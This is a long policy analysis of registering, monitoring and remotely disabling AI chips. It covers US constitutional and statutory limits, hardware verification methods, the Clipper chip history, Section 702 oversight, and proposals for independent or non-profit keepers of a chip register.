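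Her argument against a back door starts from cases in which courts treated the source code of encryption software as protected speech. Cloud companies' encryption also expresses their public commitment to privacy, so forcing them to write code that breaks it would make them contradict their own message. Courts would then apply the strictest constitutional test, and an order exposing everyone's data to find a few dangerous models would fail because it is too broad. Criminals could also evade detection by adding their own encryption or splitting the work into smaller jobs.

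Courts have not decided whether the government could demand access to a monitoring mechanism built into AI chips, according to *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024). They came close in 2016, when Apple fought an order to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI then found another way into the phone. The paper suggests that such mechanisms should collect only a few facts, such as whether a training run exceeds a compute limit, and never the training data.

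The government's best reply is that it needs the code to work and doesn't care what it expresses. Since 1994 a federal law has required telephone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out authorised wiretaps, and courts have not treated this as forcing engineers to speak. A cloud company could also tell its customers that the law requires the back door, so they wouldn't mistake it for the company's own opinion. Lu says code can be both functional and expressive. But if advertising privacy were enough to turn a technical rule into compelled speech, a bank could try to escape reporting rules by advertising its discretion.

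A court might therefore apply a more lenient test. The Supreme Court did so in January 2025 when it upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed the First Amendment applied but gave considerable weight to the government's fear that China could collect Americans' data. A general back door might still fail that test if officials could get what they needed in a narrower way.

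Lu's argument for allowing simple reports is stronger than her argument that back doors are always compelled speech. Customers probably have a better argument under the Fourth Amendment, but even if it stopped officials from using a back door without a warrant, the government might still be able to have one built.

### What would the government owe before a shutdown?

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. Judges decide what process is due by weighing the owner's loss, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act. The Ohio company's chips cost about $300 million, so the government would normally have to give the company notice and some kind of hearing before ordering them disabled.

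In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1981 for inspectors who order an immediate halt to dangerous mining. A warning that a model was about to help terrorists would fit the same exception. The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act appeared to forbid officials to disable chips "without due process". Because of the emergency exception, even a statute with that wording might let officials shut chips down before hearing from the owner.

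The small firm that rents 2,000 of the chips has a weaker claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's funding, even though they might have to move. The government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. If officials shut down the whole Ohio data centre, they could make the same argument about its tenants. The firm would have a better case if it could show that it was the real target.

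A hearing may protect an owner less when the government cites national security. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have given Ralls notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. But the court did not decide whether the projects were dangerous, and officials could still keep the classified evidence secret. A chip owner might likewise win the right to reply without learning the main accusation.

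Congress has also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agency actions as arbitrary. Companies can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond the agency's legal powers. If Congress added a domestic register and off switch to the export law, it would need to remove that exemption to give chip owners the usual right to challenge agency decisions in court.

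Courts are more willing to block a president who acts without any statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. That precedent would help against a shutdown order that no statute authorised, but much less against one based on a broadly worded chip law.

The owner might get no compensation either if the government only stopped it from using its chips. The government must pay when it takes property for public use, so it would probably owe money if the Pentagon took over the Ohio company's chips for its own work. But during the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work, and the Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines.

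Modern courts also consider how much the owner lost and what they could reasonably have expected when they bought the property. The government might therefore have to compensate owners if it permanently shut down their chips. But someone who bought chips knowing that they contained a government off switch would have a weaker claim than someone whose chips had one added later.

### State "right to compute" laws

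Some states have tried to add their own protections. The first such law, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), passed in April and allows restrictions on owning or using computers for lawful purposes only if they are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". That interest must be "of the highest order", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it.

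The test resembles the strictest one in American constitutional law. *Communications and Technology*, published by ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, says a similar New Hampshire bill "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government". The Act covers permits and conditions on use, so a Montana agency would have to justify licensing AI chips or disabling them. A register alone might not have to meet the test, because owners could still use their chips as they liked.

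Montana's Act does not bind the federal government. It defines the government as state and local bodies only, and one section confirms that it doesn't override federal law. A state couldn't do so anyway, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. In 2005, for example, the Supreme Court let Congress ban home-grown medical marijuana that California allowed. Montana could still refuse to help run a federal register. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress can't order local police to carry out background checks on gun buyers, and the same rule would stop Congress from making them inspect data centres.

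Other states have moved slowly. New Hampshire's bill went to further study in 2026 and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. A bill in Ohio was still in a House committee in March, according to the Ohio Legislature's record. Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, which supports such laws, reports that opponents at the Ohio hearings mainly objected to data centres' water use. Critics also fear that the laws will hinder ordinary state and city regulation of AI, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

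### Europe and China

European Union courts would ask more directly whether a chip register collected too much information. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that limits privacy must be necessary and proportionate to its aim. The EU's data-protection law also restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, but it does not protect companies. A list of corporate chip owners would contain little personal data unless it named the individuals who controlled those companies.

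In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' real owners, because such wide access intruded too far on the owners' privacy. OHGOOD's plan to publish chip registry entries by default could therefore face the same objection in Europe if the entries named individuals. The same court has generally rejected blanket retention of everyone's communications records. It lets governments order such retention in response to a serious threat to national security, provided the order is temporary and a court or independent body can review it.

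China also has privacy laws, and people there can sue government agencies and sometimes win, particularly against local officials. But the courts answer to the Communist Party and can't strike down national laws. In 2017 the chief justice publicly denounced judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea, and a law passed that year requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. If Party leaders wanted to search the data collected under a US-China chip agreement, a Chinese customer could not ask an independent court to stop them.

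## Can hardware limit what a government sees and controls?

Hardware can partly limit what a government sees and controls. Engineers can build checks that show an official roughly where a chip is, or how much work it could have done, without revealing the customer's data. These checks can't show whether the work is dangerous, and whoever can change a chip's software can often change the limits too.

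### The Clipper chip

The US government tried something similar in 1993. The year before, AT&T had announced a device that encrypted telephone calls, and officials worried that criminals would use it to evade wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it instead. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011).

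Clipper phones encrypted each call with a fresh key. They also sent a 128-bit field containing a copy of that key, encrypted with the chip's own second key. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's second key. Police who had recorded a call would read the chip's serial number from the field and ask both agencies for their halves. They could then combine the halves to decrypt the call's key and listen.

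A receiving chip decrypted a call only if it got a valid field. But it didn't have the other chip's secret key, so it could test the field only with a 16-bit checksum. Blaze experimented on a related card that the NSA had given him, and found that a computer could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 (2^16) attempts. The caller could then use the NSA's strong encryption with a field that police couldn't use to decrypt the call.

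NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that the technology still met its basic design goal and was "available on a strictly voluntary basis". Because it was voluntary, criminals could buy something else. Blaze doubts that his discovery caused Clipper to fail. He blames the growing database of keys, which would have been a tempting target for spies, and the cost of a special chip when software could encrypt calls for almost nothing. AT&T made the only full product that used the chip. By the end of the 1990s, the government had relaxed the export rules it had used to promote Clipper.

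Customers could reject Clipper because they had a cheap alternative. Most buyers of AI chips don't have one, so a control built into Nvidia's chips could last much longer even if customers hated it.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

A trusted server checks a chip's location by sending it a random number and timing how long the chip takes to return the number, signed with the chip's secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

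IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that some radio and satellite links are faster than fibre. A cautious estimate would therefore use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, which widens the circle to 1,500 km. Using several servers can narrow the area to where their circles overlap.

A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Columbus would show that the Ohio company's chips were not in China. They could still be in New York, Chicago or Toronto, and the official would learn nothing about the tenants. One such reply also could not distinguish Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, which would be a problem for anyone tracing smuggled chips.

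A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a dishonest operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than its physical limit. Honest operators' signals are often slow too, because they rarely take the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might travel 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. After some experiments with real signal times, IAPS estimated that a cautious test might fail to confirm a chip's correctly reported location more than half the time.

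That would be tolerable if a failed check led only to a phone call. But IAPS also discusses "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it can't prove its location, much as some printer cartridges work only in one part of the world. Chips in one data centre usually share internet connections, so a routing problem in Ohio could stop all 10,000 at once.

GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but IAPS cites researchers who faked its signals with equipment costing about $200. The server-based method is more secure but reveals less. Adding servers nearby would make it more precise without any change to the chips. In tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the method placed an older chip within 270 km of its declared site and a newer one within 44 km. IAPS sees clear advantages in greater precision, such as finding large clusters, so officials would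 have a reason to keep adding servers.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a different design, which would limit what the server learns. The chip contacts the server without identifying itself, measures the delay and works out its own position. It then reports only that it is in a permitted area, so an official could not get a more precise answer from the chip just by adding servers.

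Smugglers might still get around the location check. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract a chip's secret key. A computer in Malaysia could then answer the check in place of a chip in China. They propose identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead, and in small tests their method correctly recognised up to 100 per cent of chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that smugglers could fool the check by using unusually fast private fibre or hacking the servers. The check also can't find a chip that isn't installed and connected.

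Engineers have already made a basic version work on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that software for a full system would cost under $1 million, and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's protection against reinstalling old software is probably too weak, so a secure system could need new chips.

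Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a method that needs no monitoring software. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Data centres already replace chips when hardware fails, at a rate of about nine in every 2,000 a year in one study. BIS would need a register to choose from, but it would learn only whether the owner still had the chip nearby.

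### Checking the work without reading it

A cloud provider can use its invoices to work out the most computing a customer could have done. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that this limit depends on how many chips the customer rents and for how long. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the small firm's 2,000 H100s perform about 8 × 10^17 operations a second, so they would need almost four years to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting level in President Biden's order. If the firm has rented them for three months, the provider can rule out a training run of that size on those chips without looking at the firm's work.

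Telling training from inference takes more information. A large training run keeps many chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little to the internet. Inference serves outside users, so more data goes in and out, and the load usually varies with demand. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers and found that they often already collect data on load and traffic to improve their services.

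Software can look for these patterns. Using records of more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computer system, researchers trained programs that could identify, with 95 per cent accuracy, which of ten model designs was running. Heim and colleagues doubt that this result would hold in commercial data centres, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Customers who wanted to hide a training run could also alter its pattern, though this would probably slow the run down.

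Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 jobs, ten of which are large training runs that it must report. If the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind, it will flag nine or ten of the large training runs and about 50 other jobs. More than four-fifths of the customers reported to the government would have done nothing that needed reporting.

The MIT result also shows that usage records can reveal the type of model as well as the size of a job. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already sends similar data, including power use and chip activity, from customers' machines to Nvidia. The company has published the installed program's code, so customers can check what it collects, and says the program can't change their settings. But software that a government wanted for tracking chips could also help it monitor workloads.

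### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Suppose the small firm needs to prove that its training data contains no virus genomes, without showing anyone the data. It could use confidential computing, which some AI chips, including the H100, support through a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The firm would load its data and an agreed test program into this area. The chip would run the test, then sign a statement identifying the program and giving the result. The inspector would check the signature and see only "pass" or "fail", though both sides would have to trust the chip's maker.

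The firm also must not be able to swap the data after the test. To prevent this, it can give the inspector a hash of the data before training, much as in Shavit's scheme. If the firm mixes a secret random number into the data before hashing it, the inspector can't test guesses about the data against the hash. A hash made this way is called a cryptographic commitment.

If the firm commits separately to thousands of pieces of its training record, the inspector can later ask to check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the pieces were false, 300 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300). These checks could also run in the protected area. A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could in principle keep the pieces hidden without a trusted chip, but proving a whole training run this way would take an enormous amount of extra computation.

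A commitment covers only the work that the firm declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting power sensors outside the chips to look for undeclared work. If a chip were secretly doing a second job, the declared job would run too slowly or the chip would draw too much power.

The government could still misuse a system that answers only yes or no. It could ask whether the training data contained a particular leaked memo, and one answer might identify the newspaper's contractor. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) warns that careless designs could increase surveillance, and calls for limits on who may see the information and how they may act on it. A law would also need to restrict the government to a fixed list of questions.

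As of late 2026, the simpler checks were much closer to use than the more private ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, but says versions with strong protection against tampering need more research. It describes counting operations inside the chip as the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal.

| Check | What an official would learn | What exists |
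|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Rough distance from a server | A prototype on H100s; Nvidia is developing its own version |
| A chip that locates itself | Whether it is in a permitted area | A design |
| Billing records | The most computing a customer could have done | Records that providers already keep |
| Usage patterns | Probably training or inference, and perhaps the type of model | Good results in research tests |
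| Confidential computing | The answer to an agreed question | Protected areas on chips; early research on proofs about training |
| Operation counter | How much work the chip has done | A proposal |

None of these checks overcomes dsj's objection that inspectors can't single out the dangerous uses of AI chips. Confidential computing could keep a test for dangerous work private, but someone would first have to write a test that recognised such work reliably. Hardware can therefore do more to protect privacy under rules that limit where chips are or how much they compute than under rules that limit what people may use them for.

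### Sharing the keys to an off switch

Hiding a customer's data does not prevent an abusive shutdown. To guard against one, each chip could be designed to obey a shutdown order only if several people had signed it, such as three out of five keyholders. Clipper also split its keys, but the agencies holding the halves gave them to the police, who could then use the complete key on other recorded calls from the same chip. With shared signatures, nobody would hold a complete key, and each signature could apply to a single order naming particular chips.

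Suppose a president wants to shut down a critic's chips and has a 20 per cent chance of coercing each keyholder, independently of the others. The probability that at least three give in is:

10 × 0.2^3 × 0.8^2 + 5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5 ≈ 0.058

The abuse therefore succeeds about 5.8 per cent of the time. If one official controls all five keys, the president has to coerce only that person, and the success rate returns to 20 per cent.

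Real keyholders might not be independent. If there were a 10 per cent chance of a crisis in which the president could coerce all five, the risk would rise to about 15 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.058). Adding keyholders whom the same president could dismiss wouldn't help much.

Requiring all five signatures would reduce the original risk to 0.03 per cent but also make a justified shutdown harder. If each keyholder were available and willing to sign 90 per cent of the time, an order needing three signatures would succeed 99 per cent of the time, and one needing all five would succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

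With a licence that keyholders must renew, by contrast, the chip stops if they do nothing. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a version in which the chip uses up its licence as it computes. If every renewal needed four of the five signatures, the president could stop the chips by getting two keyholders to refuse, which would succeed about 26 per cent of the time. Requiring more signatures protects owners from a shutdown order but makes it easier to stop their chips by blocking a renewal.

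Shared signatures are an established technique that some cryptocurrency owners use to protect their money, but nobody appears to have built them into an off switch for AI chips.

### Updates can change the rules

The chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, would count the signatures. Whoever could install new firmware, normally the manufacturer, could therefore change the rule from three signatures to one. If the president also had a separate 20 per cent chance of coercing the manufacturer, the total risk would be about 25 per cent (1 − 0.942 × 0.8), which is worse than giving one official all five keys.

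Designers could require the keyholders to approve every update, but that would delay urgent security repairs. They could also build the rule permanently into the chip, though nobody could then correct a mistake.

CNAS describes another control, much less intrusive than workload monitoring. Each chip would be able to exchange data at high speed with only a limited number of others. This would prevent very large training runs, and no one would need to look at customers' work. But CNAS wants exporters to be able to change the limit later, as AI methods improve. If a future government lowered it from 10,000 chips to 100, the Ohio company would still own all its hardware but could no longer use it for large jobs.

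Expiring licences would force owners to keep updating their chips, which CNAS also counts as an advantage. This would help fix security flaws, but it would also stop owners from refusing an update that gave the government more control.

A company can change how it uses monitoring software even if the chips stay the same. When Nvidia first announced its fleet software, it called the service optional. By the end of 2026 it planned to make foreign neoclouds install it.

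### The argument over hidden access

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged back door in its H20 chip. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about the alleged back door.

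Nvidia's security chief denied in an August blog post that its chips have backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also opposed American proposals to add such features, arguing that hackers could exploit them and that Nvidia's processors run medical scanners and traffic systems as well as AI. Nvidia later told Reuters that neither it nor anyone else could disable its chips remotely, as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

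Nvidia wanted to keep selling chips in China, so it had a commercial reason to make this argument. The argument is still strong against remote shutdown, because someone who stole the keys could stop thousands of machines at once. It is much weaker against a location check that can't interfere with the chip's work, and Nvidia is developing one.

Nvidia cites Clipper as a warning about back doors. Clipper's key database supports that warning better than the flaw Blaze found, because anyone who stole the database could have decrypted calls that police had never had permission to intercept. The flaw let callers evade the government's access but didn't let strangers listen to their calls. CNAS also treats Clipper as a bad example, but points out that hardware controls can protect owners too. The security module in an iPhone, for instance, blocks unauthorised software and helps deter theft.

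Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it would not create the dangers Nvidia describes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the wording it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is weaker than a ban because, on its own, it would not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch voluntarily or Congress from requiring one later.

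Chinese buyers also have no easy way to check Nvidia's denial. They can read the published code of its monitoring program, but proving that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function is much harder. If a future agreement required an off switch, publishing the switch's design and naming who holds the keys would let buyers judge the risk, and some might then buy a different chip.

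## Which oversight institutions could restrain the register's keepers?

Courts and Congress's auditors are best placed to restrain the officials who keep a chip register, because a president can't dismiss judges or those auditors. Inspectors general and independent boards inside the executive branch can also find abuses, but President Trump removed many of these officials in 2025, and the Supreme Court has since made it easier to fire the heads of independent agencies. Foreign inspectors might expose chips that a government hides from its rivals, but they would have little reason to protect that government's citizens.

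### What supporters of chip controls propose

Sastry and colleagues suggest five safeguards. Governments should leave small owners and ordinary chips alone, use methods that protect privacy, and control chips in advance only where punishment afterwards would not be enough. They should review their lists and thresholds at least once a year and write limits on the regulator into law.

Leaving ordinary chips alone was easy when the paper appeared because, by its estimate, only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres. It gets harder to leave ordinary chips alone if the threshold has to fall as training becomes cheaper.

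Governments usually fine or sue a company after it causes harm, which works if the company can pay. No company could pay for a pandemic, so the paper's rule about punishment allows controls in advance, but only for catastrophes and threats to national security. A newspaper's search of leaked documents would rarely qualify, because prosecutors can act after an illegal leak.

A yearly review can loosen the rules or tighten them. The paper recommends that regulators drop a control once anyone can buy the item freely, and add one when a technology becomes riskier. If BIS conducts the review, it could lower a threshold and bring thousands more owners under the rules without a vote in Congress. Congress could let BIS raise a threshold by itself but require new legislation to lower one.

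Sastry and colleagues recommend that the law limit what information regulators may request and whom they may regulate. They also recommend public comment on new rules, whistleblower protection, inspectors general, judicial review, advisory boards and public reports. They cover these measures in a single paragraph, so evidence on whether they work has to come from other fields.

### Following one search through the system

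Suppose the register logs rentals, and a political appointee at BIS wants to use those records to find out who is helping a newspaper from a data centre in Ohio. Several limits could stop the appointee, each at a different point.

First, Congress could fix the register's purpose in statute by listing the permitted uses, such as tracing smuggled chips, and making every other use a crime. The list would have to be specific, because an exception for "national security" or "any criminal investigation" would let an appointee search the register legally by opening a leak inquiry.

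BIS would find it harder to ignore that list if a separate office kept the register. BIS would have to send that office a written request naming the chips and the suspected violation, and an official with no stake in the case could refuse. This protection disappears if BIS also receives a complete copy of the register, so the law would need to forbid bulk transfers.

Congress could require a warrant for customers' names and workloads even where the Constitution doesn't. The appointee would then have to persuade a judge that the contractor had probably broken the law. Congress could also require a judge to approve any shutdown in advance, so that the contractor doesn't lose its business before anyone hears its side. In an emergency, the chips could be shut down first, with a hearing within a day or two.

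An access log can expose searches of the register that officials try to hide. It records who searched for what and why, and the person searching can't edit it, but it only works if someone else reads it.

An inspector general, an internal watchdog with its own investigators, can read the log and ask why BIS inspected a political donor more often than a competitor. Published statistics let outsiders make a rougher comparison. With only a few hundred owners, a company could tell from even a yearly count of inspections, refused transfers and shutdowns whether its treatment was unusual.

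An expiry date is a slower restraint. It ends the register unless Congress renews it, so officials who have stretched their powers must eventually defend doing so in public. The law should also specify what happens to the data after the register ends, because a list of owners remains useful even when no one has the power to update it.

None of this would reveal chips that the government had exempted from registration for its own use. The register could list them in a classified section open to congressional committees and auditors, which would keep a military cluster's location secret from the public.

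### The FBI's searches of Americans' messages

The closest test of these limits is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. This includes messages that Americans send them, and the FBI may then search the collection for an American's name. A chip register that logged rentals would pose a similar problem, because officials would collect the data to find smugglers but could then search it for other people.

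A court opinion released in 2023 described some of the abuses. An FBI analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the grounds that foreigners might be trying to influence the candidate. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were linked closely enough to foreign influence to meet the rules. The FBI had also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd.

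Congress tightened the rules for searching Section 702 data in April 2024, and the annual report of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) lists the changes. An FBI employee who wants to search for an American must now write down a reason and first get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The system leaves out Section 702 data unless the employee deliberately includes it. The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days. When the FBI searches for a member of Congress by name, it must generally notify congressional leaders and that member. A chip law could require similar notice when officials look up a news organisation or a campaign.

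The number of searches fell sharply, according to ODNI's report and its fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*:

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

That is a drop of 94 per cent in three years, though the number of searches had already fallen by more than half before Congress acted. The FBI had begun changing its systems earlier, partly under pressure from the surveillance court. ODNI attributes the drop to technical controls, new policies and greater caution among employees.

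The figures count all searches, proper and improper, so they can't show how much abuse the reforms prevented. Some agents may have given up useful searches to avoid the paperwork. The FBI also counts each distinct search term once a year, however many people use it, so the figures leave out repeat searches. If BIS counted this way, an official could look up the Ohio company every morning and add only one to the year's total. Public reports on a chip register should give both the number of searches and the number of owners they concerned.

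The 2024 law also banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, except to prevent death or serious injury or to meet the government's duties in a court case, such as giving a defendant favourable evidence. ODNI reports 1,081 crime-only searches in the latest year, all for court cases, compared with 113 for that reason the year before. ODNI says the number varies with the prosecutions under way. That may be right, but an outside auditor should examine a nearly tenfold rise in the use of an exception.

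One safeguard in this system is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which doesn't depend on the FBI or the Justice Department. Its 11 members are federal judges chosen by the chief justice, and the government must submit its rules for collecting and searching the data to the court. In February 2025 the court refused an application to collect intelligence about drug trafficking because the rules for the NSA and the CIA did not clearly state the stricter standard for information about Americans. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the new version seven weeks later.

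Congress could give a court the same job for a chip register, with BIS submitting its search rules each year. But the surveillance court works mostly in secret and usually hears only the government's side, although it can appoint outside lawyers to argue the other. In the drug case, it objected to missing wording but accepted the programme itself. Still, officials had to change their rules before they could use them, whereas the Justice Department's audit may come six months after a search. An audit that late would do little to help a company whose chips BIS had already switched off.

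### An expiry date that ran out

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, and it passed the 2024 reforms as part of a two-year renewal. Members who wanted stronger privacy protections could bargain for them because the intelligence agencies needed their votes to renew the law.

KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan for controversial spy* (2026), a report from the radio network NPR, describes how Republican defections defeated extensions of five years and 18 months at the next renewal in April. Members of both parties again failed to secure a warrant requirement for searches about Americans, which they had sought for almost two decades. Intelligence officials said the requirement would make the programme less effective. Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, told Congress that agencies shouldn't need separate permission to look at information they had already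 collected legally.

The House passed a milder bill, which would have required a written justification to ODNI for every search and punished deliberate misuse with up to five years in prison. But Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, and the Senate would not accept it. Congress extended the old law for 45 days instead.

Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that on 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension of Section 702 and left for a recess. The effect of a lapse was disputed, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026). One reason is that an older provision lets surveillance continue under existing court approvals until they expire.

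An expiry date therefore guarantees little more than a debate. It produced real reforms in 2024 and none by the June 2026 deadline. Congress could make the date more effective for a chip register by ordering officials to delete the records and disable any shutdown system on the day the law ends. The government would then have more to lose from a lapse, but that might also make frightened legislators more willing to renew the law unchanged.

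### Watchdogs whom a president can dismiss

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors. She reasoned that if she did, the president could send the notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later.

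President Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, including Section 702. That left one member, and the board needs three to make formal decisions. A judge found two of the removals illegal in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended that ruling. The board still published a report in September 2025, which concluded that intelligence agencies had updated their privacy procedures as required.

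Congress might try to protect the keeper of a chip register by creating an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms. Until 2026, the precedent for this was a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress stop presidents from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without a good reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that courts at first applied the decision broadly to similar boards.

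On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises the president's executive power because it makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. The president, he wrote, must be able to remove the people who exercise that power for him.

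A chip commission that could refuse transfers, fine owners or switch off chips would almost certainly fall under the same rule, so the president could replace its members whenever they refused a request from BIS. The Supreme Court left open whether Congress may protect officials who exercise no executive power. An office that only stored records and answered requests might qualify, but the government would argue that keeping a register Congress has ordered is part of carrying out the law. Giving the office more power to stop abuses would weaken its claim to protection.

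A second ruling on the same day shows how narrow the exceptions are. The justices let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her post while she challenges her dismissal. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. Roberts wrote that the opposite result would turn her legal protection "into little more than at-will employment" (quoted in Ballotpedia). The Court has connected the Federal Reserve's special position with the first national banks of the 1790s and early 1800s, and a chip register has no comparable history. The vote was only five to four. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas called the decision "an unprecedented incursion on the Executive Branch" (quoted in ABA Journal).

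Congress could instead give the job of checking to people who don't work for the president. The head of the GAO, Congress's audit office, serves for 15 years and can be removed only by Congress. A GAO audit led the federal gun-tracing agency to delete records it had kept illegally. Under a 1986 Supreme Court decision, though, an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The GAO could therefore read the chip register's logs and publish what it found, but it couldn't run the register itself, and only a court could block a search.

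A chip law that relied on the GAO and the courts would also have to get information to them. It could require automatic monthly transfers of the access log to the GAO and let whistleblowers go directly to congressional committees. Otherwise the GAO and the courts would depend on the agency to report its own misconduct, or on an inspector general who might have just been fired.

### Could a non-profit keep the records?

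The register could also be run outside government. In one proposal, manufacturers and buyers would report to an international non-profit, which might encourage accurate reporting with a refundable deposit instead of the threat of prison. The maker of a new chip would pay perhaps 5 per cent of its price, and whoever later owned the chip would get the money back in five yearly instalments if the records were accurate. For the Ohio data centre's chips, at about $31,000 each, the deposits would total roughly $15.5 million, which is the most that an official who disliked the company could cost it.

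But under the same proposal, national regulators would investigate and prosecute serious cases, so the milder penalty would not replace the harsher ones. The proposal also suggests that the non-profit might later collect more exact locations and evidence of how owners use their chips. A private body can expand its mission too, and voters can't remove its directors.

Private custody would be most useful against casual requests. An American official who wanted the contractor's name would have to serve the non-profit with a legal demand, which the non-profit could challenge in court. But a government can pass a law forcing companies within its borders to hand over the same facts directly. The proposal accepts this, and treats each state's access to the records of its own chips as the minimum.

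SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, shows how far private custody protects data. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued secret subpoenas for records that SWIFT stored at its American data centre. The public learned of this only in 2006. SWIFT later stopped storing European messages in the United States, and the Treasury had to negotiate with the European Union for access to them.

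Under the 2010 agreement between the EU and the United States, Europol, the EU's police agency, checks whether each American request for SWIFT's bank-transfer data is narrow enough. Overseers, including an EU appointee, can watch the Treasury's searches as they happen and block any that break the rules. SWIFT had been unable to refuse a subpoena while its data was in Virginia, but the EU could bargain once the data was in Europe. A chip register might gain similar protection if its records were in a country that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily pressure. It would lose that protection if every government kept a national copy.

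### What nuclear and chemical inspectors are allowed to do

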